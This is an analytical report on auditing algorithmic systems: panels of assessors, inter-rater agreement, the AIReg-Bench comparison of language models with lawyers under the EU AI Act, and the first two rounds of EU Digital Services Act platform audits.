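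Jackson and colleagues conclude that non-experts reason from values, adapt to the context, and can do more than detect errors. This seems fair, but the study does not show that non-experts' verdicts would be right. The researchers supplied the "expert" ratings, Eric may have primed people to think about social disadvantage, and nobody tested a working system or applied a law. The researchers also acknowledge that the participants had no personal stake in the systems.

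The study found no significant link between participants' backgrounds and their risk ratings, and the researchers suggest that organisers should worry less about demographic representation and more about good deliberation. The evidence is too limited to support that suggestion, because only five people in the sample were immigrants or refugees and 14 had a disability, so the study could have missed substantial differences.

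Non-experts can do more when they have access to the system. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which 17 people without technical training used a tool called IndieLabel to examine software that detects toxic comments. They found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, and used their own or their communities' experience to find others. Industry practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) had trouble recruiting suitable people for such audits and turning their reports into changes. *WeAudit* (2025) tries to solve the second problem with a workflow that helps users describe harms in a form developers can act on.

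### How to combine the judgements

Once a team has a lawyer, a data scientist, a psychologist and several applicants, it needs a way to reach one opinion. If they simply meet and talk, the most senior or confident person is likely to have too much influence. A better procedure would be as follows:

1. Everybody receives the same evidence, and rates the questions they are competent to answer alone and in writing, with reasons.
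2. The chair circulates the ratings and reasons without names.
3. The panel discusses the points on which members differ, and works out whether each disagreement is about facts, law or values.
4. Members rate again, and the report includes both rounds and any dissent.
5. A person named in advance, normally the auditor who signs the opinion, makes the decision and explains any departure from the panel's view.

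Assessors provide more information when they rate separately. Suppose five assessors each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a factual question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If four of them defer to whoever speaks first, the figure falls to 70 per cent. Separate initial ratings also let the auditor measure how far the assessors agreed before they influenced one another.

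The calculation assumes that everyone is equally competent and that there is a correct answer, but neither assumption holds throughout the audit. Four applicants should not be able to outvote the lawyer on who has the burden of proof, and the lawyer has no special insight into what it is like to contest a rejection.

The rule for reaching the verdict can matter as much as the votes. Suppose three legally trained members disagree about the career-break deduction, which is unlawful only if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

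| Member | Particular disadvantage? | No justification? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The tool fails if the panel votes on each question and derives the verdict from the answers, but passes if the panel votes only on the verdict. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Voting question by question suits an audit better, because the published reasons will then support the conclusion and each question can go to the people who are qualified to answer it. The panel should choose its voting rule before anyone sees the ratings, or the chair could pick the rule that gives the desired result.

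Recorded dissent is useful to people outside the panel, such as a regulator or judge, who may find the psychologist's objection the most important part of the report. Recording dissent may also discourage the auditee from presenting a narrow decision as a unanimous endorsement.

### Are panels too slow, unrepresentative or easy to capture?

Panels take time, and a company that updates its software every two weeks cannot convene one for each release. Auditors can save panels for recurring questions, such as whether a hiring tool may penalise career breaks at all, and use routine tests to check that each new version complies with the answer. Delays can also have causes other than deliberation. In the DUO case, almost eleven months passed between the first news reports and Algorithm Audit's analysis of students' origins. The statistics office supplied the data on 6 May 2024, and parliament had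 the analysis by 22 May.

The objection that panels are unrepresentative is harder to answer. After the scandal, the Dutch education ministry invited about 5,000 students whom DUO had checked to discuss their experiences, and 83 came, fewer than 2 per cent. They may have been the angriest or the most confident, so nobody could use the meetings to estimate how many home visits had gone badly. The meetings were still worth holding. The students said they accepted the need for checks but objected to how inspectors had carried them out, and the ministry decided to revise the guidelines for home visits. An auditor who learns of a burden this way can then survey people to find out how common it is.

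A panel also tends to accept the question it is given. The ministry's discussions led to better home visits, but a Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. A panel's terms should therefore allow it to say that a system should not exist.

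The most serious concern is control over the panel, because an auditee that picks the members can choose people likely to give the answer it wants. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends involving the people most likely to be harmed, but it also reports that critics accused HireVue, a recruitment software company, of misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned, which included interviews with outside stakeholders. Readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to see the audit report.

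DUO also chose and hired its auditor, and the findings were still damaging. It probably helped that journalists and parliament were watching, that the origin data came from an independent office, and that Algorithm Audit published its code. Most providers of hiring tools face much less scrutiny. For them, it would be safer if trade unions, equality bodies and professional associations nominated the panel, or if a board that oversees auditors kept a list from which to draw members at random. The provider could object to a member with a conflict of interest, but only in writing, and the auditor should publish the objection.

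## Do assessors agree with one another, and can language models match them?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who assess the same case separately reach the same verdict. When it is low, drawing a panel at random achieves little, because another panel drawn the same way could reach the opposite verdict. A provider that fails one audit then has a good chance of passing the next, and an employer comparing two CV-ranking tools can't tell whether one is better or just had a more lenient auditor.

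Assessors can agree on a verdict and still be wrong. In *Bridges*, the police officer who saw no bias in the false alerts made a statistical mistake, and ten colleagues might well have made the same one. Disagreement is more informative, because if two auditors give opposite verdicts on the same evidence, either one is wrong or the law has no settled answer yet.

Two auditors rarely examine the same system at the same time. The yearly platform audits allow only rough comparisons, such as when X changed auditors or Wikipedia's results changed, because the service may have changed as well. Experiments in which several people rate the same documents provide better evidence.

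### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading. Suppose two auditors each pass 95 of 100 tools. They both pass 91 and both fail one, so they agree on 92 per cent. They would agree on about 90.5 per cent if each assigned the same number of passes and fails at random. They agree on only one of the nine tools that at least one of them failed.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people judged how language models had reasoned about European human rights cases. They agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a model had carried out a given step. But their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, because their answers varied so little that they would often have matched by chance.

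Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, and can also take into account how far apart two scores are:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For example, two auditors score four tools from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

| Tool | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 1 |

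The observed disagreement is the average squared difference, 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over every pair of the eight pooled scores, which is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. If the auditors had instead scored tool B as 2 and 4, and tool C as 4 and 2, the pooled scores would be the same, but the observed disagreement would be 2.5 and alpha would fall to 0.375.

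Weighted kappa works in much the same way but compares only two sets of scores. It calculates the disagreement expected by chance by pairing every score from one auditor with every score from the other. Here the expected disagreement is 3.5, which gives a kappa of about 0.86. Squaring the differences makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the agreement measure alpha, suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and a verdict that could force a company to withdraw its product arguably needs a higher threshold.

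### Six assessors and 120 documents

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to a controlled test of audits under the AI Act. Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write some. They chose eight high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam monitoring, and five articles of the Act: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). The model invented AI systems for these uses, devised subtle ways in which each could breach an article, and wrote documentation that showed the breach without stating it outright. For a third of the 120 extracts, the researchers aimed for compliance instead.

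Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student rated the extracts after a training session on the Act. They could consult commentaries but not language models. Three of them read each extract, scored from 1 to 5 how probable it was that the system complied with the article, and gave written reasons.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just below his minimum for tentative conclusions. If it was calculated from squared differences, it implies that two raters typically differed by about 1.2 points.

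Two assessors accounted for much of the disagreement. One's scores leaned 0.917 points towards non-compliance and the other's 0.600 points towards compliance, so a system that received a 2 from one might have received a 3 or 4 from the other. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues rightly kept their scores, since removing raters who disagree with the rest would make almost any group look consistent. The result is still mildly encouraging, because consistent bias is easier to correct than random error. An auditor who learns that she scores nearly a point lower than her colleagues can re-examine her borderline cases.

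The raters disagreed most about Article 10, followed by Article 15, both of which rely on words such as "appropriate". The widest split was over a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5 under Article 9. The average was 3.7, although none of the raters considered the case middling.

Raters can also accept the same facts and still reach different judgements. One extract described a fictional provider's traffic-safety system, which had learned mainly from data on affluent city centres. Outlying districts had about 35 per cent of the road network but less than 12 per cent of the incident reports. The system's risk scores for poorly covered areas were 17 per cent lower on average. The provider had partly corrected this and warned users about the rest.

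The raters gave this system 2, 3 and 3 under Article 10. All three noticed gaps in the data. The rater who gave it a 2 did not go down to 1 because the article has few clear-cut requirements. One of the others credited the provider for describing its data and its attempts to correct the data, but noted that it had not reported the effect of those attempts. The third considered a warning insufficient.

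A score of 3 could mean either that the rater is unsure how the law applies or that the rater is sure the system complies only in part. An auditor should distinguish between these, because more legal research might resolve the uncertainty, but the provider would have to fix a system that complies only in part.

### Do lawyers agree more in other areas?

Even after decades, lawyers still disagree about what makes a consumer contract unfair. A 1993 EU directive treats a term that the parties did not negotiate individually as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. For *AGB-DE*, Braun and Matthes (2024) asked lawyers from two German consumer organisations to identify clauses that a court might declare void. In a pilot, two of the lawyers agreed on 76 per cent of clauses.

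Their disagreements always concerned the law or court rulings, never the meaning of the clause. Many involved deliberately vague legal terms, such as "unreasonably long" in the German Civil Code's limit on payment deadlines. What counts as unreasonable has changed since the 1970s, when letters and bank transfers took days.

Other studies report similar or lower agreement. In *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023), people whose jobs involved carrying out contractual obligations labelled sentences as fair or unfair, with an average kappa of 0.64. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports that annotators of privacy policies had a kappa as low as 0.49 for ambiguous categories. The tasks and scales differ too much to rank these results, but 0.651 does not look unusual for a judgement of this kind.

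Greater seniority may not improve agreement. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) had three groups look for legal issues in contracts. Agreement was 0.72 among senior lawyers, 0.77 among junior lawyers and a perfect 1 among outsourced legal staff. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic that mainly measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, so a consistently harsh rater does not lower it. The gap between senior and junior lawyers is small. Still, people can agree because they all follow the same simple procedure, and experienced lawyers may differ because they see more ways to read a clause.

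### How close did language models come?

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same extracts, the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They then compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean, in points | Scored higher than the humans | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
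| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

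Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 extracts, and when it differed it was usually stricter. o3 mini was more lenient than the humans on over half of the extracts and stricter on only two. An auditor who relied on o3 mini would pass many systems that lawyers doubted.

Leniency is hard to remove with instructions alone. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average lean from 0.458 to 0.125 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good systems from bad ones. Withholding the text of the article lowered its kappa to 0.654, so models evidently benefit from seeing the law. Two smaller models trained specially on legal text had kappas of 0.183 and 0.596, lower than all ten.

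Gemini's 0.863 measures agreement with the median of the three lawyers' scores, which is easier to match than any single lawyer's scores because a median reduces the effect of individual differences. The gap between 0.863 and the lawyers' 0.651 therefore doesn't show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers. A fairer test is whether a model's scores are closer to those of the other two raters than the scores of the rater it would replace. On 60 extracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three raters, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two of the three, and the other seven models passed for none.

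Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini were both lenient, and their kappa with each other was 0.92, much higher than either had with the humans. A provider that consulted both and cited their agreement as support would mostly be reporting a shared bias. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* makes the same point about three models that labelled privacy policies and agreed with a kappa of 0.858, since models from different companies probably share much of their training data. The three models were 81.3 per cent accurate where the human annotators had been unanimous, but only 57.7 per cent accurate where the annotators had disagreed.

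### Limits of the experiment

An auditor of the CV-ranking tool cannot apply these figures directly, because Article 13 was not among the five articles. Assessors might agree even less about Article 13, because compliance depends on what recruiters understand, which documentation cannot show.

The systems were also invented. The raters mostly found the extracts plausible, giving them a median rating of 4 out of 5, but the traffic system's provider disclosed its own shortcomings in unusual detail. A real provider might leave out the figure for outlying districts, and the assessor would have to notice that it was missing. Since one model wrote all the documentation, the breaches may follow patterns that other models easily recognise. If providers knew that a model would assess them, they could also write their documentation to get a favourable result.

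Rating one article at a time simplifies the task further. In a real audit, a weakness in the data might matter less if staff could reliably catch the resulting errors, so the auditor would have to consider Articles 10 and 14 together. Marino and colleagues interviewed compliance professionals, who described long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. A single reading of one document leaves out those exchanges.

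Only two of the six raters listed AI regulation as a specialism, and they had no court rulings on the Act to guide them. Their median is the opinion of careful people with legal training, not a correct answer as a court's final ruling would be. If a court later held that a warning cannot make up for unrepresentative data, the score of 3 that two raters and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the traffic system would be too generous.

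### Newer models and current tools

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Tests from 2026 cover related skills. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest run by the German company regenold, in which five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems answered 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the specialist assistants beat all three general-purpose systems.

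Even those two had no clear lead in correctness. In the simpler round, they answered 89 and 90 per cent of the questions fully correctly, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-5.5 with a basic document search. They won largely because their answers were shorter and cited fewer irrelevant provisions. The questions test knowledge of the Act more than the ability to judge a system, yet some of the marking was debatable. The most common fault was to answer "not necessarily" where the person who wrote the question wanted a plain no. Virgolin and colleagues accept that marking this as a fault may partly reflect that person's preference.

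Newer models may also disagree with people in a different way. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) examined cases where a model's answer differed from a human's. In these cases, most models usually answered "hard to say" when the person took a side, while GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 usually took the opposite side. An auditor can easily spot a "hard to say" answer and refer the case to a person, but can't tell from a confident answer alone that a person would disagree with it.

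The compliance tools companies can find online are much less capable. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, ten of which used no AI. Most could help users work out whether their system was high-risk, but each of Articles 9 to 15 was covered by only four or five. In the reports the researchers collected from eight questionnaires, an average of about 65 per cent of sentences contained a hedge such as "may".

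One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to "high-risk" when the user objected. The second answer was right, but a provider could just as easily object to a correct verdict, and the chatbot might change that too. In contrast, the scores of the better assistants in regenold's contest barely changed when a simulated user challenged every answer.

### What makes assessors more consistent?

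Training is the most obvious remedy, but neither study measured agreement without it, so it may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The raters in *AIReg-Bench* had a training session and instructions to study the Act for an hour, and alpha was still only 0.651. The people who labelled contract sentences practised on ten examples first. A more promising exercise would be to have auditors score the same 20 past cases and then show each of them how much higher or lower their scores are than the group's.

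Worked precedents address the cause that Braun and Matthes identified, disagreement about what vague law requires. After the pilot, their lawyers wrote down agreed interpretations of the troublesome provisions and decided to choose the more consumer-friendly reading when in doubt. This probably made their labels more consistent, but only one lawyer assessed each remaining clause, so nobody could check. Such a tie-breaking rule can also make a group more consistent by giving its members a common bias. That bias suits a consumer organisation, but an auditor who always favoured applicants or providers would need a legal basis for doing so.

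*CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) bases its labels more closely on court rulings. Annotators labelled a clause "clearly unfair" if it made consumers sue in another country, because the Court of Justice had ruled against such clauses. They labelled clauses that let a company change its terms unilaterally only "potentially unfair", because the court had not yet ruled on them. Auditors under the AI Act could use the same labels, although almost everything would be "potentially unfair" for now.

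The best measured results for precedents come from language models. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, left the official policy text unchanged and had a model derive a short list of decision rules from 240 to 480 labelled cases. Each rule states when it does not apply, and within each part of the policy the exceptions come before the violations. On two collections of offensive posts and one of contract terms, adding the rules raised a standard accuracy score by 4.2 to 11.1 points over the policy text alone. Because the rules reproduce the labellers' judgements, they would also reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

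Using several raters has the firmest support, at least in theory, because individual errors partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.651, the combined ratings of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.85, and those of five about 0.90. As with majority votes, this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. In *ACORD* (2025), a study of contract drafting, a student and two attorneys rated each pair of clauses, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled their disagreements.

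Such care takes a lot of time and money. At the recommended 20 minutes each, the 360 ratings in *AIReg-Bench* would have taken 120 hours. Braun and Matthes spent about €110,000 on a collection in which most clauses had only one assessor.

A language model could serve as a cheap additional rater. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where feasible, so that they assess every company in the same way. In *EADC* (2026), a model and a legal expert marked 36 answers about compliance, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.79. The study recommends keeping human review for ambiguous answers and those where the model and the expert differ widely.

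An audit could reasonably have two people and a model score each criterion separately, then send any criterion where scores differ by two points or more to a third person. The model would be most useful for catching oversights, such as a missing test result. It would be less useful where competent lawyers disagree, because models have also been less accurate in those cases. Someone with the authority to interpret the law has to decide those cases.

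## What have the yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU shown?

Since 2024, the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU have had to publish an independent audit every year. Nineteen services published one in late 2024, and 23 did a year later. These audits cover working systems used by millions of people, so they are better evidence of how auditors handle vague legal duties than experiments with invented documents. Most verdicts were favourable, but the auditors usually let the platforms decide what the vague duties meant.

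### How the regime works

Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these companies to commission an audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers the company's duties under the DSA and any voluntary codes of conduct it has joined under the Act. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give access to all relevant data and premises.

The article also rules out some conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It cannot charge a fee that depends on the audit's result, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses the auditor and can replace it after a year.

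The European Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, analyses together with the first 19 reports. For each duty, the auditor needs reasonable assurance and reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive.** The company complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the verdict.
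- **Negative.** The company did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same opinion as one that fails 17. The company then has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them.

Each company supplies the benchmarks, which are the measures or definitions that an auditor uses to judge its compliance. Zornetta quotes Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, who calls this an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". When the Commission consulted on the regulation, the big accounting firms warned that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence. The Commission, however, wanted to leave room for good practice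 to develop.

Three of those firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The social network X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Most auditors followed the ISAE 3000 standard, but FTI and Holistic AI did not. FTI used its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024).

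### Two rounds of results

Zornetta counted the verdicts in the first 19 reports. The table shows nine of the services and the totals for all 19.

| Service | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple App Store | 77 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| YouTube | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
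| TikTok | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 46 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

"Partly compliant" is probably a kind of negative verdict rather than a "positive with comments". The legend in the audit of YouTube that Google (2024) published equates partial compliance with "negative – except for". The overall totals also fit this reading. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the first round at 72 per cent positive, 17 per cent positive with comments and 11 per cent negative, leaving out duties without a verdict. In Zornetta's totals, the partly compliant and non-compliant entries together make up 132 of 1,195 verdicts, which is also 11 per cent. AliExpress has no non-compliant entries in the table,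 but on this reading it probably had 19 negative verdicts, tied with LinkedIn for the most of any service.

In the second round, KPMG counted 79 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations as positive, 15 per cent as positive with comments and 6 per cent as negative. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because a single failure is enough to make it negative. For the first round, KPMG initially reported negative overall opinions for 18 of 19 services, but its later chart gives 84 per cent, which would be 16.

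KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store in the first round and advises companies on the DSA, so it has an interest in reporting steady progress. Anyone can check its count against the published reports, but a fall in negative verdicts does not necessarily mean that platforms treated their users better.

The two rounds did not cover the same services. Four platforms had their first audit in the second round, and one of them, the adult site Stripchat, received a positive verdict on every duty. X changed auditors and went from nine negative verdicts to none. X's improvement explains little of the overall fall in negative verdicts, since nine verdicts were less than one percent of the first round's total. Many platforms probably also fixed faults that the first auditors had pointed out.

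Results improved for some duties and worsened for others. Under Article 16(5), a platform must promptly tell people what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. The share of negative verdicts on this duty rose from 15 to 43 per cent, the highest for any duty. Auditors can test compliance by taking a sample of reports and checking whether and when the platform notified the person who made each one.

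The audits also found errors in published figures. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the online fashion retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report. It also found that Booking.com had misreported how many orders it had received from national authorities about illegal products. Few outsiders could have discovered either error, because they cannot see the internal data.

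### The duties that concern algorithms

KPMG's figures for the second round of audits show how auditors judged the main duties in the six DSA articles that deal most directly with algorithms.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label advertisements and explain their targeting, Article 26(1) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Do not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, Article 26(3) | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
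| Explain the recommender system's main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users switch between versions of the recommender, Article 27(3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Protect minors with "appropriate and proportionate" measures, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the documents behind that assessment for three years, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
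| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer a recommender without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Article 34 requires platforms to keep documents for three years. This is a legal rule, and 87 per cent of the verdicts on it were positive. The article also requires platforms to assess systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Only 32 per cent of the verdicts on this duty, which is a legal standard, were positive without comments.

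The auditors' comments on risk assessment were mostly about procedure. A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Albert found that at least three auditors in the first round recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when a feature meets this test. None of the three concluded that the platform should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

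Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found the same pattern at YouTube. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score its risks, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them or looked for risks YouTube had missed. The Delegated Regulation seems to require more, since auditors must analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". However, most of the Regulation's detailed instructions concern how the platform carried out its assessment, so a procedural audit is easier to defend.

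EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, because algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel objects that these risks are a reason to examine the systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar disclaimers. EY compared YouTube's code and model documentation with YouTube's public list of main parameters and found that they matched. This shows that the list was accurate, but not how the recommender affects users.

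In the first round of audits, between 13 and 25 per cent of verdicts on recommender systems were negative, depending on the duty, and in the second round none were. KPMG still found that many platforms gave too little detail about how much weight each parameter has. A user might learn, for example, that watch time and likes both affect the feed without learning that one counts far more than the other.

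### Who defined the vague words?

Before auditing Facebook, EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY's report therefore repeats the text of each DSA article as the audit criterion and adds Meta's definition where there is one. Holznagel found no passage in which EY interpreted the DSA or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

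Holznagel reports the first two definitions below, and Solarova and colleagues the third.

| Words in the DSA | What they apply to | Meta's definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Timely" and "without undue delay" | Handling users' complaints, Article 20(4) | 72 hours |
| "Frequently" | Suspending users who post manifestly illegal content, Article 23(1) | Seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block |
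| "Reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor | The ban on advertising based on profiling minors, Article 28(2) | The age the user stated |

These definitions have some value because they turn vague duties into rules that an auditor can test, and publishing them lets outsiders criticise them. Three days to handle a complaint may well be reasonable, but seven infringements seems generous. Holznagel calls it surprisingly friendly to infringers.

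The third definition makes the duty much easier to meet. A 14-year-old who claims to be 30 counts as an adult, even if the account's behaviour strongly suggests otherwise. Meta shows no advertisements to users who say they are minors, which goes further than the DSA requires but does not protect children who claim to be adults. EY could confirm that Meta applied its definition correctly without finding out how many children still saw targeted advertisements.

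Holznagel argues that an auditor who adopts a platform's definitions checks compliance with the platform's reading of the DSA, whereas Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA itself. On this view, a platform's benchmarks can supply units of measurement but cannot determine what the law means. The regulation is ambiguous, because it tells auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the platform's benchmarks. It also lets an auditor criticise a benchmark and still give a positive verdict, so EY could have called 72 hours too long and passed Facebook anyway.

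Auditors have a reasonable defence for not interpreting the DSA themselves. Accountants are not judges, and if each firm made its own interpretation, two platforms with the same practices could get different verdicts. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but sees this as an advantage, since regulators and courts, who now mostly see the platforms' own interpretations signed off by auditors, could learn from several competing ones.

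An auditor that refuses to interpret the law can also overlook a breach. Facebook and Instagram reset users' choice of a feed without profiling, and EY did not criticise them for it. An Amsterdam court later ordered Meta to stop the resets. EY had probably never asked whether Article 38 requires the choice to last.

FTI was more willing to set its own criteria. Article 14(1) requires terms and conditions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". FTI ran readability tests on X's terms, disclosed the benchmark it used, and concluded that a child of 12 or 13 with average reading skills could understand the terms. It also found that X had spread its explanation of content moderation across several links, and recommended putting it in one place.

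### Four audits of the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, and on TikTok, by KPMG. They recorded how each auditor checked compliance with three duties that concern algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change the recommender | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | EY checked that the option was available and easy to reach | KPMG could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the year |
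| No advertising based on profiling minors | EY said it had validated how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no figures | EY accepted the user's stated age | KPMG left TikTok's ability to detect age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| No advertising based on sensitive data | EY found that advertisers could choose only from approved targeting options | EY relied on a contract that made another party responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords |

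Methods varied even between audits by the same firm. For YouTube, EY tested whether changing a setting had any effect, but for Meta's platforms it checked only that the setting existed. The Facebook and Instagram reports had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the two services have different users.

None of the checks on sensitive data would catch indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" might still reach mostly diabetics by selecting people interested in glucose monitors and sugar-free recipes. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine who received the advertisements.

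Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of its evidence. The other platforms received positive conclusions even though their auditors faced similar difficulties and often gave less evidence. This gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to say little about what it could not test.

The pattern rests on only four reports by two firms, and confidential annexes may contain evidence that EY left out of the public versions. KPMG was also right not to give TikTok a positive verdict, because reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for the whole year and KPMG's evidence did not cover it. EY may have had the same gap in its evidence and given a positive verdict anyway, which would be more worrying. Publishing the sample sizes and error rates behind each verdict would let readers check. Solarova and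 colleagues would also add behavioural tests with simulated users.

### No verdict while the Commission investigates

In the first round, auditors gave no verdict on 53 duties, about 4 per cent of those that applied, because the Commission was investigating the platforms concerned. These included the most important duties. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion on assessing and reducing systemic risks.

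EY said it could not be sure its evidence was sufficient, because the Commission's investigation of Facebook might produce significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this approach in its guidance. Albert suspects that the firms are also worried about liability, since a positive opinion could look negligent if the Commission later found a breach.

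Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate and rejects several possible justifications for them:

- **The law does not provide for them.** Nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it.
- **Confidentiality does not require them.** The platform can remove sensitive details from the public version of the report, and the auditor can still do the work.
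- **The platform did not obstruct the audit.** EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully.
- **The right against self-incrimination is a weak excuse.** Companies have only a limited right of this kind, and the auditors did not rely on it.

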